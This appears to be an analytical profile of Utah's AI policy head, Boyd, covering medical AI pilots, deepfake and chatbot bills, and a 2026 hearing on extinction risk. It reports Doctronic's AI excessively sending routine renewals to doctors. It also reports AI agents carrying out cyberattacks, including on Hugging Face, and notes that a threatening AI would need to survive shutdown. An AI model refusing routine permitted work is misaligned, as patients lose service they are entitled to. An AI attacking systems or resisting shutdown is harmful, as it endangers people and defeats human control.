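Doctronic's contract names the rates to measure but sets no minimum for them, so it is hard to judge whether 91% is good enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a later deal. According to the office's summary of that deal, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic would have missed the first target on either figure, assuming the office counts agreement the same way for both companies.

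Boyd drew attention to the opposite kind of error, telling the Associated Press that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious and had often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. But his slides call the overcaution "good", and his office wrote in the data sheet that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic seemed keener to do so, as its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

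In about August 2026, seven months after its launch, the pilot was in phase one and doctors were still approving every renewal. Utah had therefore not yet tested the unsupervised renewals that most worried the board. The contract's first 12 months ended on October 24, so the pilot needed an extension from the office to continue.

### Other agreements

The office approved more medical pilots despite the dispute. By March 2026, it had agreed to a 12-month test of whether dental hygienists with an AI tool for reading X-rays can make certain diagnoses without a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The Legion agreement excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), and the system must pass a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

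In October the state announced further pilots in prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The companies include August AI and Nolla Health. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large hospital systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

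Nolla's pilot appears to go further than Doctronic's, which only allows renewals of what a human has already prescribed. Nolla's covers first prescriptions for acne, according to *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026). More pilots may follow, since Boyd asked the medical board in his slides to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

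## What does he say about regulating AI and about its dangers?

The pilots apply a view Boyd has held since his first months in the job, that the state should study one use of AI at a time, try it out where it can, and write permanent law afterwards. He explained this most fully to Pluribus News in November 2024, when he said some states wanted to turn AI into "basically a regulated industry" and called this "premature and kind of overreach at this stage".

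Utah's leaders thought much the same before they hired him. The Utah Legislature's *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), slides for a Senate committee that February, includes the line "We can't regulate what we don't understand".

### The case against a comprehensive law

Boyd argues that existing law already covers much of what worries people about AI. Employers who discriminate break the law whether or not they use software, so states that write AI rules for hiring are not entering "a totally unregulated realm". He also thinks it is too early for a general AI law. Speaking as a scientist, he said he sympathised with the worry about "killing the baby in the cradle", because AI was already in use but still "very immature compared to what it's becoming".

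He wants permanent rules to be based on evidence. When a mitigation agreement expires, the office can tell the Legislature what happened in Utah and what a lasting rule should look like. He planned to spend two to four months on a typical subject, because after a year and a half "the industry has already moved on anyway". He held much the same view in April 2026, when he told StateScoop that "no one is going to have the whole answer". He said the state had to make some bold attempts, then listen carefully and change them quickly.

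His office also considered three existing kinds of regulation it could borrow from, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing Update* (2024). The state could treat AI like a human professional who needs a licence, like a medical device, or like software whose makers track bugs and monitor performance. For mental health chatbots, Utah chose a list of best practices because no standards existed for licensing an AI product the way the state licenses a person, according to KUER's *Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices* (2025).

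Lawmakers in some other states think waiting is the greater risk. Pluribus News told Boyd that these lawmakers argue companies already use AI to screen résumés and set rents, and perhaps in health care, so a state that doesn't act quickly will never catch up. Boyd said he was "sympathetic to that, absolutely", but thought existing laws were "fairly adequate" in many cases.

His reply is only partly convincing, because although discrimination law can make a biased hiring program illegal, somebody has to notice the bias first. A rejected applicant may not know that software read her résumé, and she can't easily compare her result with other people's. If companies had to disclose or test such systems, she would have a better chance of using the law Boyd relies on. His argument is stronger against comprehensive regulation than against a narrow duty to disclose. His office recommended disclosure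 rules for mental health chatbots even though Utah already licensed therapists.

Boyd also worries about acting too late. He told Pluribus News that social media "got so big that now it's really, really hard to govern", and he again compared AI to social media in Government Technology in 2025. Margaret Busse, who heads his department, said in KSL's *The trust factor* that Utah had not solved the problem of social media and now saw AI companies collecting and monetising data in the same way.

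These two worries conflict, and Boyd has not offered a general test for deciding when to act. He told Pluribus News only that Utah wanted to "intervene at the right time". His office has acted earliest on uses of AI that affect people's private lives, starting with therapy, followed by deepfakes and companion chatbots.

### Deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic images, video or audio made or altered with AI. Boyd told Government Technology that he did not want the government to censor or prohibit content, "generally speaking", but that trust and transparency were important. He doubted that deception would go away. "Lying is a really old technology," he told KUER in July 2025. Busse added that tools for detecting fakes were still at an early stage, so the office was looking for ways to help honest users show that their content was authentic.

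Both ideas went into H.B. 276, a deepfake bill the office helped develop for the 2026 session. According to Cabrera's *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance* (2026), the bill would require large platforms to disclose provenance data, which show how an image or video has changed. Platforms would also need a person's consent before anyone used their tools to generate an intimate image of that person. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances AI bill to ban nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, require provenance metadata* (2026), a machine-written summary of a hearing, reports that Boyd helped explain the bill. It also reports warnings from an industry group and a think tank that state mandates could fragment technical standards.

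Provenance data fit Boyd's dislike of censorship, since viewers get more information and nobody has to remove anything. But the data mainly help honest people, because a forger can strip them out. The consent rule prohibits some content, though only a narrow kind with an obvious victim.

### Companion chatbots

Boyd is interested in companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, partly for cultural reasons. In StateScoop's 2025 article *Utah partnered with a nonprofit to boost its AI governance*, he said that Utah "really values family and culture", so his office was emphasising questions that other regions might neglect, such as how companions would affect families, youth culture, romance and religious communities.

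H.B. 438, the 2026 bill on companion chatbots, dealt mostly with children. Under the version Cabrera describes, a chatbot would have to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and could not produce content for them that promoted suicide, self-harm or sexual behaviour. According to Citizen Portal's *Senate committee advances bill to restrict AI "companion" chatbots aimed at children* (2026), another machine-written summary, Boyd told a Senate committee in March that a companion had to simulate a relationship with the user and be designed around engagement instead of tasks. An airline's friendly booking assistant would presumably fall outside that definition. An industry group still called several provisions "unclear, overly prescriptive and difficult to operationalize".

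Boyd does not object to people seeking emotional support from a chatbot. He told the SCI Institute that mental health support was a top use of AI and that government should give the technology "a clear pathway" to develop and potentially benefit residents. He seems to object instead to products whose main purpose is to keep people talking.

### Health care

In March 2026, Boyd listed his priorities for AI in health care as access, rural needs, and keeping and empowering health workers. He wanted AI to handle tasks routine enough for it to do safely, such as diagnosing pink eye or a urinary tract infection, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Access, rural healthcare and work retention are priorities* (2026). He denied being for or against AI. "We're pro trying things and finding what works," he said.

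He has also said that patients are easy to leave out of the conversation because professional societies are organised and politically active. He told the SCI Institute that for the mental health study, the office spoke to adults living with mental illness, people in care facilities and parents of affected children. They described their interests "very differently from the caregivers". This may help explain why he was willing to go ahead with Doctronic despite the medical board's objections.

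Boyd seems to have loosened his standard of evidence. In July 2024 he told Fierce Healthcare that chatbots were "really unreliable" and that the state would not authorise their use in mental health care "without clinical evidence that they work". Doctronic later began renewing prescriptions with little evidence about renewals, which the pilot was supposed to gather. The cases differ, because the 2024 remark was about therapy and doctors were checking all of Doctronic's early renewals. Boyd had also said at the office's launch that trials would gather data for later policy. Still, requiring evidence before a product is used is stricter than gathering it during a trial.

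### The transparency bill

Boyd's office mostly deals with companies that use AI. In early 2026 the Legislature also considered rules for the developers of the most capable models. H.B. 286, by Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required them to publish child protection plans and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $3 million, according to *The trust factor*. Fiefia said developers would also have to report incidents.

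The bill was not part of the Pro-Human AI Initiative, the governor's programme for most of the state's AI work. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) record that the committee approved it 8–0 on January 27 after hearing from the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, parents' groups and industry. The minutes don't list Boyd as a speaker, but that doesn't show that he opposed the bill. Pluribus News had suggested that month that Utah's light regulation of AI might help it avoid conflict with President Trump, who was trying to block state AI rules. But the White House called H.B. 286 "unfixable", and by late February it had stalled on the House floor.

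### The hearing of September 15, 2026

Seven months later, Boyd himself raised two similar ideas, developer reporting and whistleblower protection, with the Business and Labor Interim Committee. *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* describes the meeting as fairly mundane apart from the subject of human extinction, which had come up after news of cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from people in the industry.

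Boyd told a committee meeting that if AI advanced very far, it was "not unreasonable" to think it dangerous to have entities around that were "way, way more capable than humans". But he said progress so far had "not manifested in a way that's a real extinction level risk", and his office was not recommending that the state adopt an "extinction threat plan". AI was advancing rapidly, he said, and watching the issue was "the prudent level of attention at this moment".

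Representative Ken Ivory, a Republican from West Jordan, had been listening to podcasts that described the stakes of AI as existential, and was "a little surprised" that Boyd's office was not more concerned. He asked what the state should be doing, and invited Boyd to put his mind at ease about the podcast he had listened to "at 3 in the morning".

Boyd replied that superintelligent AI could pose risks to humanity but was probably far enough away that "no one really knows what to do that far ahead right now". This argument is weaker than his point about present capabilities. If nobody knows what to do about a serious danger, that is a reason to start working on it, unless the danger is so distant that early work would be wasted. His argument is more persuasive as a comment on what one state can do, particularly through an office of about nine people with no power over the leading developers.

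He favoured more transparency. He said the recent hacking incidents had involved cutting-edge models not available to the public, and that nobody knew whether companies had disclosed every problem. He therefore suggested that lawmakers could consider protecting whistleblowers and making companies report what their models can do.

Senator Dan McCay, a Republican from Riverton, was sceptical for the opposite reason to Ivory's. He feared that too much oversight would let Chinese developers overtake American ones, and said that companies already faced legal consequences if their technology caused harm. He was "cautious" about expecting government to improve matters. His point about existing law resembles Boyd's 2024 argument, but it is much weaker for catastrophes than for harms a lawsuit can compensate, such as an applicant losing a job, because no company could pay for a disaster on the scale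 the committee was discussing.

Boyd's suggestions also matched Governor Cox's policy, so it is hard to tell how far he was giving his own opinion. The day before the hearing, Cox had called on Congress to set guardrails for advanced AI, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Cox wanted whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, while Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX".

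Boyd's position had shifted somewhat since 2024, when he told Pluribus News that the office was considering a general safe harbor for developers that met responsible standards. That would have rewarded good conduct, and by 2026 he was open to requiring some of it. A duty to report is still far less than the comprehensive regulation he had called premature.

### Were the dangerous models out of public reach?

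*Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* names only one incident, an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Details of this and other recent cyberattacks came out gradually and only after the attacks.

That makes Boyd's claim about non-public models hard to check. He said himself that nobody knows whether companies have disclosed every problem, so released models may have caused some of them. The same uncertainty supports his case for reporting rules, because outsiders are unlikely to spot trouble with a model they can't use.

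Even if he was right, the reassurance may not last, because a company may later release a model it now keeps private. Safety would then depend on how well the company restricted what customers could do with it.

An attack on one company does not show that AI is close to being able to cause human extinction. An AI system that threatened humanity would also have to survive attempts to shut it down and cause physical harm on an enormous scale.

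The attack doesn't contradict Boyd's judgement that the capabilities were "not there right now", but that judgement could soon be out of date, given how fast he says AI is advancing. If Utah is only going to watch the issue, it needs developers to tell it promptly when their models gain dangerous abilities. In September, Boyd was still describing a duty to report as something lawmakers could consider.
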